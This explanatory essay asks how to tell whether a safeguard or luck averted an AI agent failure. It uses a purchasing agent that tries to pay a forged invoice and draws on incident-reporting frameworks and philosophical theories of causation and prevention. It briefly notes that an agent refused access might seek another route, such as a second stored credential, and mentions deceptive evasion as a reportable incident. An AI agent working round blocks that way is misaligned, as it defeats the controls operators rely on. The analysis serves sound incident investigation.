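# Safeguard or luck: how to tell why an AI agent failure was averted

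## What an averted AI failure is and why its cause matters

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or a company's payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its advice, an agent can act on its own bad decisions. For example, a purchasing agent might read a supplier's invoice, match it to an order and send the money without anyone checking that payment.

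An averted failure is a run (one attempt at a task, from start to finish) in which an agent was heading for harm that did not occur, or that was much less severe than it could have been. For example, the purchasing agent might mistake a forged invoice for a real one and try to pay the fraudster, but the money never leaves the account. It is hard to tell why the harm was averted.

A safeguard may have worked. Safeguards are controls that someone designed in advance to stop a kind of harm: a permission check, a filter on outgoing payments, a monitor that watches the agent's actions, a required human review. Or it may have been luck, which in the plainest sense means whatever stopped the harm without anyone having designed it to. (People also call a result lucky when it could easily have gone the other way. A safeguard can produce a lucky result in that second sense, by catching something it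 would usually miss.)

Crediting a safeguard usually involves a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. An example is "Without the filter, the company would have lost the money." Nobody can observe whether this is true, because the filter was on. Investigators have to argue for it from other facts, such as whether the fraudster's account was open and whether the company's bank would have let the payment through. Some philosophers also deny that the counterfactual settles what deserves the credit.

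### Four ways for harm not to arrive

The split between safeguard and luck is too coarse for many actual cases. It helps to ask first whose doing the stop was.

The organisation that runs the agent, called the operator, may stop the harm with a control of its own. For example, the company's filter compares the payee's account number with a list of approved suppliers, finds no match and blocks the payment.

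Someone else's control may stop the failure. The company has no filter, but its bank holds the transfer because other customers have reported the receiving account. This is no accident, because somebody designed the control for such cases. But the company did not build the control, may not know it exists, and has no say in whether the bank keeps it.

The agent may stop itself, for example when it detects that the bank details differ from last month's and asks a person before paying. Stops of this kind are hard to classify as safeguard or luck. The stop was designed if the developer trained the model to query changed bank details, but not if the agent merely ran out of its allotted steps before it reached the payment page.

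Circumstances can also stop the payment. For example, the payment system may refuse it because the agent's payment credential, the digital key the system requires, expired the night before. Credentials expire by design, typically to limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. But a safeguard protects against particular kinds of harm, and nobody designed the expiry to catch forged invoices, so for this harm the expiry counts as luck.

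A person who catches a failure is a safeguard if checking is their job, as with a reviewer who checks each payment, and a circumstance if they just happened to glance at the screen. A 2026 opinion piece on Apolitical, a platform for public servants, describes a borderline case, though it involves AI-assisted drafting rather than an agent. Formal submissions on behalf of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The CPS thought generative AI might have been the immediate source. The false citations passed from one document into another, went unnoticed at the permission stage, and were found only before the main extradition hearing. The writer says that nobody had designed the earlier stages to catch this kind of error, and that such errors stop "sometimes by a control and sometimes because somebody happened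 to notice". The same question has come up for agents, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Incident Report* (August 2026) that a narrow margin in several cases had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### What counts as a near miss

In safety work, the established term for harm that nearly happened is "near miss". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use it for events that "could have but did not ultimately result in harm". They place near misses on a scale of how far a risk has progressed. The scale runs from hazards (flawed conditions of the system) to situations (where the flaw meets the outside world), then near misses, and finally events that do harm. The payment that the filter blocks and the payment that fails on an expired credential are both near misses on this scale.

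The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses a wider category. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits "AI incident" to events that lead to actual harm, and defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Hazards include near misses, which could have led to an incident, and risky elements of a system's design or training that have not yet threatened anyone.

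*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting form, which has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory criterion covers how the AI system relates to the incident, with answers such as direct cause, contributing factor and failure to act. The form therefore records how an incident started, but it has no field for what stopped it. The nearest item is optional and covers actions taken, under the headings prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation. An operator whose filter stopped the agent could tick "prevention". If an expired credential stopped it, nobody took an action, so that detail would go in the free text, if anywhere.

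The European Union's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, came closer. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services "but that was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". The definition mentions prevention but puts prevented events in the same category as events that simply did not occur, so an organisation can know that it had a near miss without knowing which kind. The directive provides for the European Commission to specify what information a near-miss notification contains, so the notification form could still require organisations to report which kind it was.

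One register, the AI Incident Database, does distinguish near harms from failures stopped by a built-in safeguard, which it usually excludes. The database is a public collection of reports on AI-related harm, with more than 1,200 incidents by the count in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). Its short definition of an incident, "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, doesn't explain how near harms differ from harms. An early field in its records, "Harm nearly missed?", was no more precise, sorting 100 incidents into 41 with harm, 15 near misses and 44 unclear. The rules for editors are more exact. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that an external factor, independent of the system, prevented the outcome, and says a built-in safeguard working as designed should not normally count. For example, a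 robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is a near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually isn't. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) had already described near harm as behaviour that would have caused harm if not for "other environmental factors", and gave Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example.

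This rule sorts cases by whether the obstacle was inside or outside the system, not by whether anyone designed it. In another of the guide's examples, which counts as a near harm, a bank employee intervenes when the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money. But the employee may have been following a procedure that the bank wrote for such scams, in which case the rule puts someone else's safeguard in the same category as luck. The guide also defines the system broadly, to include tools, operators and workflows. An editor could reasonably count the company's payment filter as part of the system, and would then have to decide whether the credential is part of it too. And since the database mostly excludes cases where built-in safeguards succeeded, nobody can use it to estimate how often they do.

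### What turns on the answer

An operator decides how far to trust a control partly on its record, and Wei and Heim list evaluating safety measures among the uses of incident data. A count of blocks is weak evidence by itself. If a payment filter blocked a hundred payments to honest suppliers, that shows only that the filter is strict. A single forged invoice that got past the filter and went unpaid because a credential had expired is evidence against the filter, even though the company lost nothing.

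That same failure is easy to repair in the wrong way. Someone in the IT department who sees the agent's payments failing could renew the credential and so remove the only thing stopping the fraudster from being paid. Repairs can also be too narrow. After the false citations, the CPS reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer. The Apolitical piece calls this proportionate, but points out that it leaves open whether colleagues can still use the same workflow and whether a designed control would catch the next error. Hoffmann finds that repairs also need to match causes when harm did occur, because security practices may reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about harm that arises from the setting where people deploy a system.

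Reporting duties mostly depend on whether harm occurred. Under the EU's AI Act, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains, a "serious incident" requires realised harm, so a near miss does not trigger the Act's reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" also covers some events that raise risk without doing harm, such as deceptive evasion. New York adopted the same definition, after an earlier version that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares jurisdictions partly on whether their incident reporting explicitly covers near misses, but a jurisdiction can meet that criterion without asking what stopped the harm.

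The cause would matter under a proposal from Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Developers of the most advanced systems would write a "national security case", a structured argument that a system poses no national security risk in public use, and would report within 24 hours of discovery any event that weakens a claim in it. Suppose the case includes the claim that a certain filter stops a certain kind of attack. An attack that the filter stops leaves this claim standing. An attack that gets past the filter and then fails by accident weakens it, and the developer has to report. (Either attack might weaken some other claim, for instance that the system would never attempt such a thing.)

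Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since people who expect a fine have reason to keep quiet. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that aviation deals with this by investigating near misses under a no-blame principle. Operators who do report an averted AI failure may also be tempted to describe luck as a working control, and the absence of harm makes that description plausible.

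The cause of an averted failure also matters for pricing insurance. Basel II, an international framework for regulating banks, treats near-miss data as an input to risk management, and insurers could use AI incident data in a similar way. Suppose that a company's purchasing agent tried ten times last year to send $20,000 to a fraudster, and every payment failed, so the company's loss record is zero. If a filter stopped all ten payments, an insurer might expect small losses next year. If the filter stopped six and the other four got past it but failed because a credential had expired, the same ten attempts with a renewed credential would cost about $80,000.

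### One payment, five versions

The theories of what prevents a harm differ most clearly over small variations on one case. A company's purchasing agent tries to pay $20,000 to a fraudster posing as a supplier. A payment filter may block the payment because the account is not on the approved list. The payment credential may also happen to have expired, in which case the payment system refuses anything the agent sends. Unless a version includes another obstacle, nothing else would stop the payment, and money sent cannot be recovered.

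| Version | Payee | What stopped the payment | Credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter alone | Fraudster | The filter | Valid |
| Filter with a backup | Fraudster | The filter | Expired |
| Two reviewers | Fraudster | Two human reviewers, both rejecting it | Valid |
| Harmless payment | Genuine supplier | The filter | Valid |
| Expired credential alone | Fraudster | The payment system's refusal (there is no filter) | Expired |

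A backup is a second thing, designed or accidental, that would have stopped the harm if the first had not. In the table's second row, the expired credential is an accidental backup. The filter stopped the payment first, but the payment would have failed a moment later because of the credential. Neither of the two reviewers is a backup for the other, because company rules require both to look at every payment. One rejection is enough to stop a payment, and both reject this one. In the harmless payment, the supplier has moved to a new bank and nobody has updated the list.

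The filter could log the same line, "blocked, payee not approved", for the filter alone, the filter with a backup, and the harmless payment. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to check a credential that the agent never got to use and phone the supplier. Once the supplier confirms the new account, the harmless payment is no longer very puzzling, because there was no fraud to prevent. The filter with a backup is still puzzling even when every fact is known, because the filter blocked a payment to a fraudster, as its designers intended, but the company would have kept its money without it.

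## The but-for test and where it breaks down

The simplest view of prevention uses the but-for test, under which a safeguard prevented a harm only if the harm would have happened without it. *Counterfactuals and Causation* (Collins, Hall and Paul, 2004) gives the test as three conditions: the preventing event occurs, the harm does not, and the harm would have occurred if the preventing event had not. By this test, the filter with a backup did not save the company's $20,000, because the company would have kept the money without the filter.

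The last condition concerns something that never happened, and philosophers long doubted that such claims were clear enough to build on. David Lewis, whose 1973 paper "Causation" did much to change that, analysed them using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. On his analysis, the claim "if the filter had not blocked the payment, the company would have lost the money" is true if, among the worlds where the filter did not block the payment, the company loses the money in those most similar to the actual world. Collins gives the exact condition in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but not C. If two events both occur, and the second would not have occurred without the first, the second is counterfactually dependent on the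 first.

To find the most similar case in which the payment goes through, we keep history as it was until just before the block (the forged invoice, the agent's mistake), make a small change that removes the block, and let events run forward from there. Lewis rules out "backtracking", that is, changing the past to fit the imagined present. Backtracking would imply that no reliable safeguard ever prevents anything. For example, the filter blocks payees that are not on the approved list, so if we backtracked from the payment going through, we would conclude that the account must have been on the list, the invoice must have been genuine, and the company would have lost nothing.

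The test's result also depends on what we imagine in place of the block. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, points out that the smallest change that removes an event may replace it with a near-copy, such as a block one second later. He says we instead imagine the event "completely and cleanly excised from history". Collins and colleagues doubt that anyone has explained what clean excision involves. Their doubt matters in practice for safeguards, because "without the filter" could mean that the filter let this one payment pass, or that the company never bought a filter, in which case it might have hired a reviewer.

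### Why people start from this test

A company deciding whether to keep paying for its filter wants to know what it would lose without the filter. The but-for test applies the same question to a past event. Maudlin (2004) links causal claims to practical deliberation in that we care what causes what partly because we want to know what would happen if we acted.

The but-for test also separates what stops a harm from what merely accompanies the stopping. Suppose a red light comes on whenever the filter blocks a payment. The payment never goes through when the light is on, and Collins explains that theories that define causation by regularities have trouble with by-products of this kind. The but-for test rules out the light as a cause, because the filter would still have blocked the payment if the bulb had failed.

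Experiments can measure but-for differences too. An operator could switch the filter off for a random half of simulated payments and compare the losses. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, notes that such randomised experiments give evidence of an average effect, which does not settle whether the filter made the difference for a particular payment. Still, Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, counts scientific practice as a good reason to keep a simple version of the counterfactual theory if we can.

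Courts start from the but-for test in negligence cases because damages should put injured people where they would have been without the wrong, which requires asking what would have happened otherwise. A doctor who turns away a poisoned patient does not owe damages for the death if no treatment could have come in time. Courts drop the test for some losses with two causes, each sufficient on its own. Accident investigators want to prevent future accidents rather than decide who pays, but they also look for factors whose removal would have changed the outcome.

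### The test on the five payments

To run the test on the purchasing agent, remove whatever stopped the payment and leave everything else as it was.

| Version | What happens without it | Result of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter alone | The company loses $20,000 | The filter prevented the loss |
| Filter with a backup | The payment fails on the expired credential | The filter did not prevent the loss |
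| Two reviewers | The other reviewer's rejection stops the payment | Neither reviewer prevented the loss |
| Harmless payment | The supplier receives money it is owed | The filter prevented no harm |
| Expired credential alone | The company loses $20,000 | The expired credential prevented the loss |

Three of these results look right. In the last row, the credential gets full credit, although nobody designed its expiry to catch fraud. The test identifies what made the difference, but not whether it was a safeguard or luck.

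The other two results are harder to accept. With the backup in place, the filter fails the test, but so does the expired credential, because the filter would have blocked the payment if the credential had been valid. If both had been absent, the company would have lost $20,000, so something protected the money, but only the pair passes the test. The same is true of the two reviewers.

Applying the test to one item at a time can therefore lead to an expensive mistake. The company could cancel the filter because the credential has expired, and renew the credential because the filter works. Either decision alone would be harmless for this payment, but together they would let it through. Testing combinations as well as single items would catch this mistake, but it would still give the filter no credit of its own.

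### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers first met this problem in cases where a cause brings something about. In **early preemption**, one cause acts and a backup never starts. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't. In **late preemption**, the backup starts, but the effect occurs before it can finish. Suzy and Billy both throw, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. In **overdetermination**, two causes are each sufficient and both run to completion, as when two soldiers' bullets pierce a prisoner's heart at the same moment. In all three cases, the effect would still have occurred if only one of the two causes had been removed. Yet people readily say that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle in both rock-throwing cases.

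Lewis proposed an answer to early preemption in 1973. On his account, one event causes another if a chain of events links them and each event depends on the one before, even if the last doesn't depend directly on the first. Suzy's rock being in mid-air depends on her throw. The shattering depends on the rock being in mid-air, because Billy has by then decided not to throw, and the bottle would have stayed whole if the rock had vanished in flight. The answer fails for late preemption, where Billy throws too, because his rock would have hit the bottle if Suzy's had vanished.

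The filter with a backup looks like early preemption, since the payment never reached the system that would have refused it. But the chain of dependence fails here too. Without the block, the payment would have arrived, but the money would still have been safe because the credential had expired. Suzy's throw stops Billy from throwing, whereas the block doesn't change the credential. Philosophers call it preemptive prevention when one thing stops a harm before a waiting backup can, and Collins and colleagues find it unclear how any of the standard tools for ordinary preemption would apply to such cases.

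Overdetermination divides people in a different way. Schaffer distinguishes individualists, who count each of two sufficient factors as a cause, from collectivists, who count only the two together. Lewis thought our opinions about such cases were too unsettled to test a theory. A footnote in Hitchcock (2007), *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes a case similar to that of the two reviewers, in which two bodyguards each put an antidote into a victim's poisoned coffee and either dose would be enough. Hitchcock thinks we are less inclined to credit both bodyguards than to blame both of two poisoners, because only the first antidote neutralises anything.

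The company's software determines whether the reviewers are in the bodyguards' position. If the system cancels a payment at the first rejection, the second reviewer is rejecting a payment that has already been cancelled, and the case resembles late preemption. If the system waits for both decisions, the two rejections are a tie. Under the but-for test, neither reviewer gets credit in either case.

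### The catcher, the wall and the window

The best-known case of preemptive prevention comes from a 1995 paper by Michael McDermott, which Hitchcock quotes. A fielder catches a cricket ball that would otherwise have hit a wall with a window behind it. Did the catch prevent the window from breaking?

McDermott reports that most people first say the catch did not prevent the window from breaking, which is the but-for answer. But an argument can change their minds. With neither the catch nor the wall, the window would have broken, so the two together must have protected it. The ball never reached the wall, so the credit goes to the fielder.

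Hitchcock sees no reason to trust the answer people give after hearing this argument over the one they would give after a different prompt. When people are told that the window was never in danger because of the wall, they lean back towards answering no. Collins and colleagues get the same reversal by describing the window and whatever stands behind the fielder as a single "protected window". They add that this doesn't happen with late preemption, where nobody comes to think that Billy's rock broke the bottle, however the two rocks are described.

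John Collins then varied the backup. If a second fielder stands behind the first in place of the wall, people are more willing to say that the first catch saved the window. If the window is on the moon, so that the earth's gravity is the backup, they are less willing to say so than with the wall. These are philosophers' reports of how people tend to judge the cases, without counts. The but-for test cannot explain the difference, because the window would survive without the catch in all three cases.

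According to Collins, our judgments depend on which possibilities we consider too far-fetched to count. Two fielders can easily both miss a ball, and in that possibility the first fielder's catch matters. A ball getting past a high brick wall is harder to take seriously, and a ball reaching the moon is absurd. This keeps the core of the but-for test, since the catch still gets credit for making a difference, but it widens the range of situations in which the catch can make one. People consider the most similar world without the catch and also nearby worlds in which the backup fails.

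### A fixed barrier or a human reviewer

Suppose a filter blocks a forged invoice before it reaches a human reviewer. The reviewer is the backup, like the second fielder. If the reviewer misses one forged invoice in five, then without the filter the company would have had a 20% chance of losing $20,000, or an average loss of $4,000. Under the strict but-for test, the company probably would not have lost the money without the filter. But Collins and colleagues also describe a version of dependence for events that involve chance, in which a cause changes the probability of its effect. Under that version, the filter deserves credit because it cut the chance of loss from 20% to zero.

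Suppose the reviewer is replaced by a fixed technical barrier, like the wall. For example, the payment system cannot send money abroad, and the fraudster's account is abroad. The chance of loss is then zero with or without the filter, so the filter gets no credit on either version of the test.

Software can be a less reliable backup than a person, however, so it would be a mistake to treat every human as a fielder and every piece of software as a wall. A tired reviewer clicking "approve" is easier to picture than a misconfigured software rule, but a rule that lets through one bad payment in ten is a worse backup than a reviewer who misses one in a hundred. Collins's proposal describes how people judge. An operator who wants to know how much a filter contributed should use the backup's measured failure rate, not how easily its failure comes to mind.

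Once the credential has expired, the payment system rejects everything, so the credential is as reliable a backup as the brick wall. But it expired only the night before, and someone could easily have renewed it that morning. A backup can be absent either because it fails when the threat reaches it or because it isn't there at all. Both are far-fetched for a brick wall, but only the first is far-fetched for the credential. So if the proposal covers both, the filter has a better claim to credit when the backup is an expired credential than when it is a permanent barrier, although either would certainly have stopped this payment.

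Unlike a ball stopped by a wall, an agent that is refused access may look for another route, such as a second credential stored on the same machine. The example assumes that the agent doesn't do this, but in a real incident an investigator would have to check before concluding that any barrier would have stopped the agent.

Under the but-for test, the better the backup, the less credit the first safeguard gets for doing the same thing. If an operator installs a strong barrier behind a good filter, then by this test the filter now prevents almost nothing.

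### Describing the outcome more finely

Defenders of the but-for test can reply that its critics describe the outcome too coarsely. Lewis's example is the hanging of the outlaw Ned Kelly. Kelly would have died eventually without the hanging, but we still say it caused his death, because he would have died a different death. Likewise, without Suzy's rock the bottle would have shattered a moment later and in a slightly different way, so the shattering that actually happened does depend on her throw.

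Lewis came to think this was a poor general solution. We ordinarily accept that the same event could have happened a little later, as when a speaker postpones a talk without cancelling it. Worse, a very fine description makes too many things causes. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the exact time of death and so becomes one of its causes. By the same reasoning, a slow network that delayed the agent's request by half a second would count as a cause of the block.

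Prevention poses a separate difficulty because the outcome is that something did not happen. As Lewis observes, it makes no sense to say that two absences differ slightly in detail. If the money stays in the account, the outcome is the same whether the filter or the credential kept it there. It is true that the filter prevented the request from reaching the payment system, and that claim passes the but-for test, but the company asked what prevented the loss of its $20,000.

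The reply does work when the harm can be measured by size. Suppose the agent starts sending $20,000 payments to the fraudster. A monitor halts it after the second payment, and the bank would have frozen the account after the sixth. The company loses $40,000 instead of $120,000, so the monitor prevented $80,000 of losses. If the harm is described only as "a loss", the monitor counts as having prevented nothing, because the company would have lost money either way. Many averted failures are of this type.

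### Lewis's later theory: causation as influence

Lewis's own repair was to replace the single question "would it have happened?" with a series of questions about how one event would have changed if another had been slightly different. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a close alternative to it, that differs slightly in time or manner. An event C influences an event E if there is a substantial range of alterations of C (C1, C2 and so on), none too distant from what actually happened, and a range of alterations of E (E1, E2 and so on), at least some of which differ, such that E1 would have occurred if C1 had, E2 if C2 had, and so on. C causes E if a chain of influence runs from C to E.

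This handles the case of the two rocks well. If Suzy's rock were heavier, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would shatter differently, but the same changes to Billy's rock would make almost no difference.

Considering several variations of each event helps less with the filter. If the filter blocks the payment a minute later, holds it overnight, or lets it pass, the money still stays in the account because the credential has expired. If the credential expires on a different date or is renewed, the money still stays because of the filter. Neither has any direct influence on the outcome, so checking these variations gives the same answer as asking the single but-for question.

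In the longer version of *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) considers the fielder and the wall and looks instead for a chain of influence from the catch to the window. The catch influences whether the ball is present just beyond the fielder's hand. Whether that influences the window, so that the catch saved it, depends on whether we count balls that fly over the wall or smash through it, or dismiss them as too distant. Lewis thinks we are entitled to either answer and that a theory should reflect our ambivalence. That may be right about how people talk, but an investigator can't use it to reach a verdict until someone decides which possibilities count.

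The theory also has trouble with all-or-nothing causes. Collins describes a world in which the first spell of the day determines what happens at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell at six. Merlin's spell causes the change, and Lewis can explain why: had Merlin chosen a different spell, the prince would have become something else. But suppose Merlin knows only that one spell and can cast it only at noon. He can no longer vary the spell, so it has no influence in Lewis's sense, although it still turns the prince into a frog. The theory has much the same trouble with a filter that can only pass or block.

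### Keeping the simple test

A few defenders of the but-for test leave it unchanged. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, says that very few counterfactual theorists still think causation requires dependence, and names David Coady as an exception. Coady (1999), in *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, called the debate about how to respond to preemption premature. Northcott argues that intuition goes firmly against the simple theory in only some preemption cases. The wall case partly supports him, since most people's first answer to it agrees with the test.

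This position is strongest when the company is deciding what to do next. The company can establish that it would keep its money if it only removed the filter or only renewed the credential, but would lose it if it did both. It therefore knows to leave the filter running when it renews the credential. Hitchcock argues that in a range of similar puzzles, once everyone agrees on the counterfactuals, there may be no further fact about what "really" caused the outcome.

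The simple test is worse for judging the filter itself. Suppose the filter blocks ten forged invoices in a month when the credential has expired, and ten more the next month, after someone has renewed it. By the but-for test, it prevented no losses in the first month and $200,000 of losses in the second, though it worked equally well in both. To compare the months fairly, the operator must ask what would have happened without the filter if the credential had been valid all along. The Halpern–Pearl definition of actual cause includes rules for when such an assumption is allowed.

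## Crediting the safeguard that acted when a backup stood behind it

The filter with a backup blocked a real fraud, but it fails the but-for test because the credential had also expired. The Halpern–Pearl definition, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001, keeps the but-for question but lets an investigator ask it with some facts held fixed. Halpern and Pass (2025) summarize it in *Causality Without Causal Models*: A is a cause of B if, given some other true fact, B would not have happened but for A. Which facts can be held fixed depends on a causal model.

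### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. A variable stands for something that could have gone differently, such as whether the filter blocks the payment. The variables here take only the values 1 (yes) and 0 (no), though the method allows more. An equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. For the purchasing agent, a plain model needs four variables and one equation:

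*loss = attempt AND no block AND valid credential*

The company loses its money only if the agent tries to pay the fraudster, the filter does not block the payment and the credential is valid. Circumstances outside the causal model determine these three variables. In the case where the filter has a backup, the agent tries to pay (1), the filter blocks the payment (1) and the credential is not valid (0), so the loss is 0.

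Such equations run in one direction. Halpern (2015) points out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that an equation setting X to U + Y does not also set Y to X − U. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, an investigator replaces its equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything downstream. Nothing upstream changes, which rules out backtracking.

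### The definition

Under the original definition and its 2005 update, the investigator may suppose, within limits, that other variables had values different from their actual ones. An operator could suppose that the credential was valid, see that the money's safety would then have depended on the filter, and count the filter as a cause. But the operator could also suppose a fraud where there was none, and so credit the filter with preventing one when it had blocked a genuine supplier.

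Halpern's modified version of 2015 takes that freedom away. The investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X does have the value x, and the outcome does occur.
2. There is some set W of other variables (possibly empty) and some other value of X such that, if X had that other value and everything in W kept its actual value, the outcome would not occur.
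3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

X can be one variable or several together. If X contains several, each one is "part of a cause" and none is a cause by itself. The third condition excludes irrelevant events. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also an actual cause.

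The case of late preemption, in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, shows why the definition holds the variables in W at their actual values. The model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle, and its actual value is 0 because the rock does not. If that variable is held at 0 and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it leaves Suzy's rock to shatter the bottle, whichever variables are held at their actual values.

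*Tracing Actual Causes* and similar papers from 2026 use the 2015 conditions largely unchanged, but researchers have kept refining the definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists a series of refinements. The latest, by Sander Beckers in 2025, extends the approach to models whose equations include chance. Analyzing an AI agent may require such a model, since the agent can treat the same invoice differently on two runs.

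### The payment in two models

In the plain model, removing the block or making the credential valid still changes nothing by itself. Holding the other variables at their actual values makes no difference, since neither change would have altered them. The company loses $20,000 only when the investigator changes both. The cause is therefore the block and the invalid credential together, and the filter is part of a cause.

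Now add a variable for whether the payment system actually refused the payment because of the credential. Call the result the refusal model:

*refusal = attempt AND no block AND expired credential*

*loss = attempt AND no block AND no refusal*

The filter acted first, so the request never reached the payment system and the refusal has the value 0. If we hold the refusal at 0 and remove the block, the agent's attempt is neither blocked nor refused, and the company loses its money. The filter is now a cause by itself. The expired credential is not even part of a cause, because with the block in place no change to the credential can produce a loss.

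Changing the attempt, the filter or the credential has the same effect on the money in both models. Only one of the eight combinations leads to a loss, and it is the same one in each. The models differ only in whether the investigator has recorded how the payment stopped. Halpern gives a parallel case in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest. In the simple model, the two are a joint cause. Adding a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning" makes the lightning the only cause.

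The refusal model also treats the filter's two months equally, since the filter was a cause of the company keeping its money all twenty times. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a system for auditing incidents among several AI agents, gets a similar result by a different method. Before it calculates any counterfactuals, the system discards every command whose effect never reached the outcome.

### Who chooses the variables

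Halpern defends verdicts that change when someone adds a variable to the model, though such changes look arbitrary. Including a mechanism suggests that the investigator cares how the outcome came about, and the verdict ought to reflect that. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern also argues that this dependence on the model "moves the question of actual causality to the right arena", a debate over which model better represents the world.

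Handfield, Twardy and colleagues, in *The metaphysics of causal models*, find this kind of answer too convenient. They quote a rule from Halpern and Pearl that arguing for one event over another as the cause in a case of preemption requires a model with a variable whose value differs according to which of the two was the actual cause. An investigator must already know which event was the cause to follow that rule.

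The worry is justified, because a different extra variable reverses the verdict on the payment. The investigator could add the variable "the filter stopped a payment that the payment system would have accepted", and make the loss depend on the attempt, a valid credential and the absence of such a stop. This variable is 0 because the system would have rejected the payment. If the investigator holds it at 0 and makes the credential valid, the company loses its money. The expired credential is then the only cause of the averted loss, so the filter gets no credit.

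There are reasons to prefer the refusal model to this one. Handfield and colleagues list three rules that Hitchcock recommends for building models. The equations must not imply false counterfactuals, they must not treat two descriptions of one event as cause and effect, and the model should leave out possibilities that are too remote. The second rule counts against this model, because "stopping a payment that the system would have accepted" describes the same event as the block, with a fact about the credential added. A refusal by the payment system would have been a separate event, at a different time and on another machine.

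The refusal model fits less well with the rule about remote possibilities. To hold the refusal at 0 while removing the block, the investigator has to imagine a payment system that receives an expired credential and lets the payment through. People who deny the fielder credit because of the brick wall will object to this too.

The plain model is enough for a company deciding whether to switch off the filter while the credential stays expired, because only what happens to the money matters. A company judging whether the filter did its job needs the refusal model and evidence that the request never reached the payment system. In *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, Fischer sees causal models as mainly valuable for showing which facts a person would have to establish to defend a given answer, even when the models do not settle who caused what.

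### A block with no threat behind it

The harmless payment is what philosophers call bogus prevention, in which a safeguard acts although there was no threat. In Hitchcock's version, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison the victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people deny that the antidote saved the victim.

For the payment, the equation is *loss = fraud AND no block*. Under the 2015 definition, the block is not a cause by itself, because without it the supplier would have received the money. But if the payee had been a fraudster and the filter had let the payment through, the company would have lost $20,000. So the genuine payee and the filter's block are a joint cause of the company avoiding a loss.

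Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable", but it is a poor result for judging a safeguard, because the filter had the same status in the plain model of the filter with a backup, where there was a fraudster. The two equations have the same form, with the absence of fraud in one replacing the expired credential in the other. No definition based only on the equations and the values can distinguish the two cases. Halpern had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

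In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock propose normality as the missing ingredient. They rank possible states of the world by how normal they are, and an imagined state can support a causal claim only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. Suppose coffee typically contains neither poison nor antidote. The actual state has one abnormal feature, the antidote, and the imagined state, in which the victim dies, has a different one, the poison. Neither state is at least as normal as the other, so the antidote gets no credit. If frauds and blocks are both rare, the filter gets no credit for the harmless payment, by the same reasoning.

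This repair can remove too much credit. In Halpern's example of a train that fails to take the left track although the switch is set to the left, the imagined state counts as less normal than the actual one. A payment system that accepts an expired credential seems abnormal in the same way. If so, the ranking also removes the credit that the filter earned in the refusal model. Andreas and Günther (2022) reject the whole approach in *Actual Causation*, agreeing with Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer that causation does not depend on defaults and that theories with defaults run into new counterexamples.

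A better model may give the same result without a ranking. Blanchard and Schaffer propose modeling bogus prevention the same way as preemption. For the payment, this could mean adding a variable for "the filter stopped a fraudulent payment", which is 0 because the payee was genuine. If we hold that variable at 0 and imagine that the payment was fraudulent, the company loses money. The absence of fraud is then the only cause of the company avoiding a loss, so the filter gets no credit. The investigator only needs to phone the supplier to check that the payee was genuine, and doesn't have to judge what is normal.

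| Version | Filter, reviewer or credential in the plain model | After adding variables for what did the stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter alone | A cause | A cause |
| Filter with a backup | Part of a cause, with the expired credential | The only cause |
| Two reviewers | Each is part of a cause | Each is a cause |
| Harmless payment | Part of a cause, with the absence of fraud | Not a cause |
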